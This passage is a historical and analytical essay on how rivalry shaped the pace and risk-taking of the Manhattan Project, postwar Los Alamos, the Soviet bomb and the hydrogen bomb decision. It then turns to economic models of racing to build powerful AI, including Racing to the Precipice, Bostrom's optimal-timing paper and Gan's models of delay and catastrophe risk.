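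The precautions could protect people only if the men with the meters found everyone in the path of the cloud and moved them in time. Waiting a few days for settled weather would have protected people better. Most of Groves's bets in 1942 and 1943 had risked money, but his decision not to wait put bystanders at risk. He made it when Germany had been out of the war for ten weeks and no other country could have built a bomb first.

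The test bomb exploded on a 100-foot steel tower at 5.30 a.m. on 16 July. Two days later, Groves told Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the test had been successful beyond anyone's most optimistic expectations. A courier took the report to Potsdam, and Stimson brought it to Truman on 21 July. Truman said that it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence", according to Stimson's diary, which Wellerstein quotes in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Churchill found Truman "a changed man" who now stood up to the Russians.

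Four days later the Army ordered its air commander to deliver the first bomb as soon after the start of August as the weather allowed. According to *Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009), this directive, which Stimson had personally approved, is the closest thing to a presidential order to use the bomb.

### A rival gone, but a war still on

This period is the closest thing in the wartime project to a test of what happens when a rival disappears. Officials learned that Germany had no bomb, and at least one of them wrote that the race was over, but they carried on at the same speed or faster. Japan could not have replaced Germany as a nuclear rival. It had done some research, but, as Byers notes, the scientists knew that it lacked the resources to make a bomb.

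The United States was still at war with Japan, however, and this is the main limit of the case as a precedent. The war had already killed tens of millions of people by the time the German nuclear threat faded, and the wish to end the war could by itself explain the continued hurry. Rotblat himself did not expect Groves to end the project as soon as Germany was beaten.

The news also came late in the project. In the summer of 1942, proof that Germany had no bomb project might have kept the Americans from building the factories at all. By November 1944 the factories were standing and the first bomb was less than a year away. The Americans may have carried on only because it is harder to abandon a crash project near the end than to decide against starting one.

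## 1945 to 1950: American monopoly and the Soviet bomb

For four years after Japan's surrender, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This period is the clearest test of how urgently a country pursues a dangerous technology when no rival has it, though an imperfect one. The war ended just as the monopoly began, so peace could also explain a slower pace, and American officials expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually.

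### The project slows down

The laboratory at Los Alamos began to empty as soon as the war ended. Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi returned to their universities, and many younger people left for graduate school. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postwar World* says that weapons work "languished" until the summer of 1946. Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer, took over as director in October 1945. Meade points out in *The Postwar Laboratory* that Los Alamos had completed its only mission and no longer had a formal reason to exist. Its future remained uncertain until the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took charge in January 1947.

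Morale was lowest in February 1946, when the town's water pipes froze for several weeks and trucks brought water up from the Rio Grande. More people left. In May, according to the history *Los Alamos*, Bradbury announced that the laboratory would stop paying departing employees' fares home from September. Undecided employees quickly made up their minds, and staff numbers settled.

The factories had problems too. Groves closed the thermal diffusion plant and part of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and DuPont insisted on leaving Hanford. The graphite in Hanford's three reactors was swelling and bending the tubes that held the uranium. Engineers feared losing all three, so in March 1946 the Army put one on standby and ran the other two at lower power. During the war, Groves had refused any design change that might delay the first bombs, but the Army now accepted lower production to make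 its reactors last longer.

The Army's main worry was polonium, which the plutonium implosion bomb needed to start its chain reaction. Polonium loses half its strength every 138 days, so only about 16 per cent remains after a year. Without a fresh supply, the existing bombs would soon be useless. So many experienced people had left Los Alamos that the Army also doubted it could keep implosion bombs ready for a war. It temporarily resumed making the simpler Hiroshima type, which wasted uranium. By early 1947, the Department of Energy writes, the atomic establishment was "little more than the remnants" of the wartime one.

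The stockpile grew slowly at first. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that only a few people knew whether the country had five, fifty or five hundred bombs. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes his speech. The Department of Energy has since declassified a table of the stockpile's size. Older reference works give higher figures, some of which Gartner lists in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

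| Year | Bombs built | Total stockpile | Older estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 264 | 299 | 369 |

The United States built four bombs in 1947 and 43 in 1948, so production rose sharply more than a year before the Soviet test. Los Alamos had tested better designs in spring 1948, and American planners by then relied on the bomb for defence against the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin from June. Military rivalry with the Soviet Union was enough to bring back some urgency, even though the Soviets did not yet have the bomb.

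Work slowed when Japan surrendered, but it had not slowed when the Americans learned that Germany had no bomb. This suggests that by 1945 the Americans were hurrying more because of the war than because of any nuclear race. Some of the slowdown would have happened anyway, because the project had finished what it set out to build.

Los Alamos soon faced new deadlines that had little to do with a rival. In July 1946 the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in a test series called Operation Crossroads. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *after the war* (2023), Bradbury used his naval connections to arrange the tests, partly to justify a future for the laboratory. The laboratory then had to prepare the test bombs and build a stockpile while its staff were leaving.

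### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

A lump of plutonium becomes critical when each fission causes, on average, one more. A lump that is too small loses too many neutrons through its surface, but metal placed around it reflects some of them back. To find out how much plutonium a bomb needed, physicists at Los Alamos built up reflectors around a real bomb core by hand and watched the neutron counters. If they added too much metal, the reaction would grow faster than anyone could respond.

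*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) describes four accidents of this kind at Los Alamos, the first in the world.

| Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 1945 | A planned burst of fission was far larger than expected | Uranium blocks blistered and swelled |
| 6 June 1945 | Water leaked into a box of enriched uranium | Non-lethal radiation doses |
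| 21 August 1945 | A brick fell onto a plutonium core | Harry Daghlian died after 28 days |
| 21 May 1946 | A metal shell slipped onto the same core | Louis Slotin died after nine days |

After the June accident, the team was using the same uranium again three days later.

Daghlian's accident happened about a week after Japan announced its surrender. He was working alone at night, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram core that the laboratory had made for a third attack on Japan. The counters showed that one more brick would make the assembly supercritical. As he drew the brick back, it slipped and fell onto the core. He pushed it off at once, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation. The laboratory then banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone, but still let them assemble critical masses by hand.

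Slotin, a Canadian physicist, led the group that did this work. He used two beryllium shells as a reflector and lowered the upper one over the core, holding it slightly open with the blade of a screwdriver. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) reports that he preferred to remove the spacers meant to keep the shells apart. Fermi told him he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on like that, and Slotin had also seen what happened to Daghlian.

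On 21 May 1946 Alvin Graves, a physicist who was about to take over Slotin's work, asked him to demonstrate the procedure. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant 1996) reprints an account that Raemer Schreiber, another physicist in the room, wrote a week later. Slotin first said that he didn't have the right materials, but then remembered that there were cores in the building and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber replied that he would leave if Slotin meant to do it in two minutes, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. Schreiber was joking, because everyone trusted Slotin's judgment.

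Two or three minutes after Slotin began, Schreiber turned round and saw a blue flash. The screwdriver had slipped and the upper shell had dropped. Slotin threw it off by hand, which stopped the reaction and probably saved others in the room. His dose was at least about twice Daghlian's.

Witnesses disagreed about the spacers. Schreiber wrote that Slotin had put in wedges to catch the shell and that they had failed. Patrick Cleary, the security guard, said that Slotin had removed the spacers, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. Neither was an ideal witness, since Schreiber had been busy with other work and Cleary didn't know what the sphere was, but Slotin's known habits support Cleary's account.

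### Habit, overconfidence or schedule?

*Criticality Experiments* warns against calling the four accidents sloppy, because thousands of troops were dying each day in 1945 and the experimenters were under immense pressure to save time. This is a fair point about the two accidents during the war, but it applies less well to Daghlian's and cannot explain Slotin's, which happened after nine months of peace. Wellerstein writes in *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (The New Yorker, 2016) that expediency had come before safety during the war, but that such speed was no longer necessary by 1946.

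The work was still on a schedule. Schreiber was in the room to check bomb parts for the Crossroads tests, and the core was due to go to Bikini. Slotin was due to go there too, and then to move to the University of Chicago. Wellerstein (2016) suggests in *The blue flash* that the demonstration was unplanned and probably more rushed than usual, though he calls this speculation. But the tests did not depend on the demonstration. Slotin could have put it off until the next day, and he set the two-minute limit himself.

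Overconfidence is a better explanation. Schreiber recommended moving people to another job as soon as they stopped being nervous about this one. He refused to blame Slotin alone, because the others knew enough to object and had said nothing. He noted that the existing rules "were nominally complied with". Fifty years later, Malenfant judged that familiarity had led people to disregard the danger, and that management had been negligent in not introducing proper controls after the earlier accidents.

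Habit made this overconfidence more dangerous. During the war, physicists had worked by hand because it let them change an assembly quickly, and they kept doing so after the need for speed had passed. A project can therefore keep taking risks that it first accepted in a race, even when it has no rival and little need to hurry, until somebody decides to stop.

After Slotin's accident, somebody did. The laboratory's deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until there was a building where people could do the work by remote control. It opened in 1947. The new rules required:

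- remote operation, unless only several unlikely and independent failures together could make the assembly critical;
- two independent devices able to stop the reaction;
- a prediction of the critical point from measurements taken safely below it;
- written operating procedures.

A memo also recommended "more liberal use of the inverse-square law", meaning that staff should keep farther away, since someone who stands twice as far away receives a quarter of the radiation. In February 1951 an accident at Los Alamos produced about thirty times as many fissions as Slotin's, but nobody received a dose because, under the new methods, the staff were watching from a distance on television.

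Stopping this work for months would have been very hard to imagine in the spring of 1945. Peace made the stoppage and the reform possible in 1946, but the laboratory changed its practices only after a second person had died.

### The American bomb speeds up the Soviet one

Soviet physicists had been interested in fission from the start. In August 1940 Igor Kurchatov and three colleagues proposed a plan for using a chain reaction. *An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that the Soviet Union had no uranium mines, so Kurchatov sent assistants to buy uranium nitrate from photographic shops in Leningrad.

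The German invasion of 1941 interrupted the work. Georgy Flerov, one of the four, was serving with the air force when he noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to start a project. Szilard had campaigned for physicists to withhold their fission research to slow Germany down, but the lack of publications also alerted the Soviet Union.

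In 1943 the Soviet government restarted the research under Kurchatov, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, according to Ord. Spies helped a great deal, most importantly Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist who had helped Peierls survey German papers and later worked at Los Alamos. Kurchatov was reading Fuchs's reports by March 1943. By one account, when Soviet theorists brought Kurchatov a result, he would compare it with the American papers in his safe and tell them to try again if it was wrong.

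Yet the project stayed small for two more years. Soviet leaders had good evidence that the Americans were building a bomb, but they were fighting for survival on their own territory. The sprint began only after the Americans had succeeded. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Stalin signed the order four years and nine days before the first Soviet test, or on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. That month Kurchatov and the physicist Isaak Kikoin reported that they had enough data on three production methods to design and build the plants, as *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) records.

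Walker finds it hard to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Japan. The American project gave Stalin a reason to hurry, proof that a bomb would work and, through Fuchs, a design to copy. The only material the Soviet project was short of was uranium. Britain and the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore at the end of the war. But Soviet troops had seized uranium in Germany, and Kurchatov thought this brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

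Kurchatov's team planned to finish a bomb in two and a half years. Problems with the production reactor delayed them by eighteen months. On 29 August 1949 they exploded a copy of the Nagasaki bomb in Kazakhstan.

Better secrecy might have kept the United States ahead for another year or two, but Flerov had inferred that the American project existed without help from spies, and nobody could have hidden the bombing of Hiroshima. The Americans had started their project to avoid facing a hostile power with atomic bombs, but ten years after Einstein's letter they faced one, partly because they had built the bomb themselves.

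### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The CIA's first forecast of the Soviet bomb, in October 1946, was its best. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows how later work made the forecasts more precise but less accurate.

| Date of forecast | Expected date of first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
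| 15 December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Same as July 1948 |
| **Actual test** | **29 August 1949** |

British intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951. Byers notes that in 1946 Compton called the American monopoly "short-lived", though he gave no date. This forecast was more accurate than his 1942 view of Germany, which had been much too pessimistic.

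The CIA's analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little usable uranium. They held to this view even when they received better evidence. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use in such quantities except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have so much ore and concluded that the programme must be going badly.

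Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as their yardstick. This was mirror-imaging, as in Compton's 1942 memo, but the American timeline turned out to be a rather good guide. In June 1947 the analysts thought that the Soviets had at best reached the stage of Fermi's first reactor. The Americans had needed two years and seven months to get from there to a bomb test, which gave a date of January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and counting from then gives the summer of 1949.

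The close match is partly luck, since espionage sped up the Soviet project and reactor trouble slowed it. But it suggests that the analysts misjudged how far the Soviets had already come more than how long the remaining work would take. They also treated January 1950 as a worst case and moved their main forecast to 1953.

The American monopoly was less secure than it seemed. Burr explains in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that the Americans had a system for detecting foreign tests in routine operation only by spring 1949. It picked up radioactive debris within days of the Soviet test, which Truman announced on 23 September. According to *JOE-1* (2009), Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up.

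### Bohr's appeal for openness

Some scientists had tried to prevent this race before it began. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged the American and British governments to tell other countries, including the Soviet Union, about the bomb, as groundwork for international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily refused. That September the two leaders signed a memorandum rejecting the idea.

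Einstein suggested that he and Bohr could approach leading scientists in other countries themselves. Bohr would not break wartime security rules.

Bohr's proposal failed because Churchill, and in the end Roosevelt, preferred to keep the project secret. But the Soviets already knew about it. In the same month as Churchill and Roosevelt's memorandum, Kurchatov wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, that he was studying about 3,000 pages of new intelligence on uranium. Telling Stalin that the project existed would therefore have given away very little. It might not have made him trust the Allies, though, and Bohr's plan did not yet include a way to check that anyone kept a promise.

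### The Franck Report

A committee of seven Chicago scientists under the chemist and physicist James Franck, including Szilard and Seaborg, made a narrower proposal in a report finished on 11 June 1945. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States public support around the world, "precipitate the race of armaments" and make an agreement on control less likely.

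The Franck Report arrived too late, because the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, had already agreed on 1 June that the bomb should be used against Japan as soon as possible. Compton sent the report to Stimson with a covering note that, in Byers's view, was meant to weaken it. In the note he wrongly claimed that the report had not considered two opposing arguments. Four days later a panel of scientists including Compton, Oppenheimer and Fermi told Stimson that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

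Franck's committee was concerned with how the first use of the bomb would affect the next decades, while the officials wanted to end a war that was killing people every day. Even a demonstration would not have solved the committee's problem, because it would have shown Stalin as clearly as Hiroshima did that the bomb worked, though it might have left more goodwill for negotiations.

### The Baruch Plan

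Governments negotiated over control of atomic energy in 1946. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting civilian nuclear material to bombs. It proposed that an international agency own all such material, from the mine onwards, and release it to countries for peaceful use.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added three conditions:

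- Violators would face "swift and sure punishment".
- No country could use its Security Council veto to block that punishment.
- The United States would give up its bombs only after effective control of other countries was in place.

The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan and proposed that all countries give up their atomic bombs at once, when only the United States had any. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to stop work on a bomb and open their country to inspection while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans, under the Soviet plan, would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could verify what the Soviets were doing. Talks continued until 1948 without success.

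Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Larry Gerber has argued that its terms practically guaranteed a refusal and let Washington blame Moscow. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm against the United States. The United States conducted the first Crossroads test about two weeks after Baruch presented the plan.

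Softer terms might not have worked either. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb ten months earlier, and he probably would not have stopped it for an agreement that left only the Americans knowing how to make one. Because the United States had a monopoly, it was in the strongest position to offer restraint but also had a strong reason not to give anything up.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

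The Soviet test revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which Teller had been promoting since 1942. It might release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, but nobody yet knew how to build it. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out programme.

The eight members present recommended making more plutonium and uranium-235 and developing smaller bombs for the battlefield. But they unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. They differed on how firmly to renounce it.

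Six members of the General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They saw a chance to set an example by limiting "the totality of war". In a separate statement, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" because nobody could confine its effects to a military target. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Their moral language was stronger than that of the other six, but their position left more room to reconsider if the Soviet Union refused.

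The majority thought that even a high chance of the Soviets building a hydrogen bomb, whatever the Americans did, did not justify building an American one. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs could retaliate with comparable effect. In terms of the earlier calculation about Germany, they thought an American hydrogen bomb would prevent very little of the harm from a Soviet one.

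Oppenheimer later added that a world with hydrogen bombs was worse for the United States even if it had them first, because more Americans than Russians lived in big cities. He also argued that American restraint might make the Soviets less likely to try building one, and less likely to succeed if they tried.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, disagreed on both points. They thought that a Soviet monopoly of the hydrogen bomb would put the United States in an "intolerable position", and that allies would see restraint as weakness. They called giving up the weapon voluntarily "foolhardy altruism". The dispute was therefore more about whether atomic bombs were enough to deter the Soviets than about whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb.

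Truman sided with the Joint Chiefs. On 31 January 1950, when Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, began to argue against the Super, Truman cut him short. That day he announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb.

The debate over the hydrogen bomb probably changed little. Sidney Souers, an adviser who took part in it, was sure that Truman had made up his mind at the beginning. A few days after the decision, Truman told his staff that there had been nothing to decide, since the previous autumn's budget had settled the matter. He said that nobody wanted to use the bomb but that the country had to have it, "if only for bargaining purposes with the Russians". Truman was also under political pressure at home, because refusing would have meant a fight with the military and with a vocal group in Congress.

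Rabi never forgave Truman for announcing the hydrogen bomb programme to the world before anyone knew how to make the bomb. Oppenheimer's view changed in 1951, when physicists found a design that worked. He said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. No change in the Soviet Union explains his shift. The attraction of a good technical idea had also kept many people at Los Alamos in 1945.

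### What the Soviets were doing

British police arrested Fuchs two days after Truman's announcement. His confession alarmed Brigadier General Herbert Loper, who advised on military aspects of atomic energy. Loper estimated the most the Soviets could have achieved if they had started early and used everything Fuchs knew. He concluded that their stockpile might equal or exceed the American one and that they might already be producing hydrogen bombs. In fact, the Soviet Union had about five atomic bombs at the end of 1950, when the United States had 299, and neither country had a hydrogen bomb. After underestimating the Soviets for three years, some Americans now overestimated them, repeating Compton's error of 1942 on a larger scale.

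But the Soviet hydrogen bomb project was real, unlike the German bomb. Fuchs attended a secret American meeting on the Super in 1946, and the Soviet government learned of it at once, according to Silagadze's *Love story under the H-bomb shadow* (2013). By 1948 a group of Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, was working on a design. In the spring of 1950, according to the memoir *Remembering Nikolai Nikolaevich Bogoliubov* (2009), the government moved two teams from Moscow to its secret weapons centre to intensify the work.

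The Soviets had therefore started before Truman's announcement, but they sped up soon after it. That timing fits both the Joint Chiefs' view that the Soviets would build the weapon anyway and Oppenheimer's view that an American programme would spur them on. The Soviets also had their own reasons to expand their programme once their atomic bomb worked. The United States first tested a full-scale fusion device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later. The United States never offered Stalin the pledge that Fermi and Rabi suggested, so nobody can say whether he would have accepted it.

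## 2013 to 2026: mathematical models and experiments on racing

Mathematical models partly make up for the fact that nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project without a German rival to see how much slower it would have gone. In a model, researchers can remove a rival, widen a lead or hide information, and work out what rational developers would do. The results depend on the assumptions, and for a developer without rivals the most important assumption is how much it loses by waiting.

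### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. This is the mathematical model that Ord drew on. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which can fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with equal probability.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
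- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.

The last term, *e*, is enmity, which is how much a team dislikes another team's victory. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Compton's remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity implies an enmity towards Germany below 1.

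The maximum capability, *μ*, sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *μ* is 0.1, any team can overtake any other by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its safety. If *μ* is 10, even dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, which will seldom change the result.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They pictured teams reaching it gradually, each repeatedly cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

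### Why a follower makes the leader less safe

The calculation is simplest when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the best team leads the second-best by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The follower has two options:

1. **Undercut the leader.** To get the higher score, the follower must set its safety just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is its payoff.
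2. **Concede.** The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. Its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.

Undercutting pays if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The highest safety level that the leader can choose without tempting the follower is therefore

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. At that level of safety, the follower gets 0.2 whether it undercuts or concedes. If the leader chose full safety instead, the follower would get 0.8 by undercutting and only 0.5 by conceding, so it would undercut.

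The follower never wins in this example, but it still reduces the leader's safety from 1 to 0.4. The leader could choose full safety if its lead grew to 0.5. Halving the enmity to 0.25 would raise safety to 0.8.

This formula predicts that the Americans would have become much more careful once they learned that Germany was far from building a bomb. They did not, so either the formula leaves out something important or the project's leaders were not making this kind of calculation.

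### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also studied races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought the second case resembled the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

A team that knows nothing can only choose its safety level by its average payoff. If it cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s*. With *n* equal teams, it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier, which lowers its average payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

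The table below applies the paper's formulas to four examples. The last three columns give the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and it is unlikely that all five are weak.

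More surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, but teams without this information have neither reason. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the enmity and on *μ*, as the last two rows show.

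This seems to conflict with the radiological scare of 1943, when ignorance about Germany pushed American scientists into new weapons work, but the model does not cover that kind of ignorance. Every team in the model knows how many rivals it has and the upper limit of their capability, whereas the Americans did not know whether they had a serious rival.

Other economists have found that more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms in their model race when the market is large enough, even though the firms expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. They also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

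### A developer with no rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* does not include a team without competitors, but its assumptions imply that such a team would choose full safety and cause no disaster, because its payoff would equal its safety level, *s*. This follows only because delay has no downside in the model except falling behind competitors, so a lone team could spend any amount of time on precautions without reducing its payoff.

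The following example, invented for illustration, adds a cost. Suppose that full safety takes so long that a successful AI loses a share *d* of its value, and that lower safety levels lose proportionally less. A lone developer's payoff is then

*s*(1 − *ds*)

If *d* is one half or less, the developer still chooses full safety. If *d* is larger, the best choice is *s* = 1/(2*d*). When *d* is 0.8, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.625 and accepts a 37.5 per cent risk of disaster. Its payoff is about 0.31, compared with 0.20 for full safety.

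In the next case, this developer has a follower, the lead is 0.2 and enmity 0.5 as before, and delay reduces the value of either team's success. The follower now has more reason to undercut the leader on safety, because a less careful AI also arrives sooner. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to about 0.34, which means a 66 per cent risk. Without the follower, the risk would be 37.5 per cent, so race pressure accounts for about 29 percentage points and impatience for the rest.

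A delay that destroys 80 per cent of the value is extreme, and the lone developer in this example takes no risk unless delay destroys more than half. That threshold depends on the simple assumption that every step towards safety takes equally long and helps equally. In practice the last precautions probably take the longest and help the least, so a lone developer might skip them even if delay destroyed much less of the value.

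### What delay costs

For society as a whole, the greatest harm from delaying superintelligence might be the deaths that occur in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also worked on the 2013 model, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

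His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 per cent, but that threshold depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If AI raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

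The 97 per cent figure also assumes that developers must either launch now or never launch. When Bostrom lets them wait while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. Safety progress favours an early launch if it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces it.

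In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers would learn most during that pause because they could test the real system. He warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by driving the work underground or into military programmes.

Even a single world government with no rival would hurry towards AGI and take large risks if it accepted Bostrom's assumptions. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that race pressure alone leads developers to accept danger.

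*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes disputable assumptions. It counts only the interests of people already alive, so it treats human extinction as bad because it kills them, not because it prevents all later generations. In a note introducing an online version, Bostrom stresses that the omitted considerations matter for deciding what is best overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

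Many people would reject the bet even for themselves. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. When he allows for this aversion to risk, the best delays become longer.

Other estimates of tolerable risk are much lower. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that humanity might reasonably accept a risk of a few per cent. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk, so a developer without rivals might still take more risk than the public would want.

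Customers also lose from delay, and the economist Li Gan estimates how much in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). In his scenario, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models at the usual pace. It can partly make up for the late start because its computing power quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to match the usual pace, and can use the rest for safety.

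If safety research is as unproductive as it can be without making this plan fail, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose all of the value of the laboratory's services over the first two years, but only 13 per cent of it over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in his main scenario, the laboratory needs to wait only seven and a half months, and customers lose about 4 per cent over five years.

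These figures rest on guesses. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. But the figures show why two people could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to wait. A company that needs revenue within two years would find the plan ruinous, while a government looking five years ahead might consider the delay a minor loss.

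### How much of the hurry comes from rivals?

A second paper by the economist Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates race pressure from other reasons to develop AI quickly. It models the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that surpasses top human experts. Three laboratories each decide how much computing power to devote to making their models more capable.

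They have three reasons to hurry. They value money less the later it comes. Arriving early improves their odds of winning a commercial prize. And each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would hurt the other two as well. A laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard, meaning the risk added up over time, by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

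Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent. The prize is a share *π* of the industry's value, set at one half, and *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning it. Gan sets *κ* at 7.5 per cent a month. For three laboratories the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule for the whole industry it is only 0.25 per cent, because the rule reflects all the danger and cannot change who wins.

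| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

With one laboratory, *N* is 1 and the formula reduces to *r*, the same threshold as under the common rule. A lone laboratory would therefore take almost four times as long as the racing ones, but it would still accept a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe rather than wait longer.

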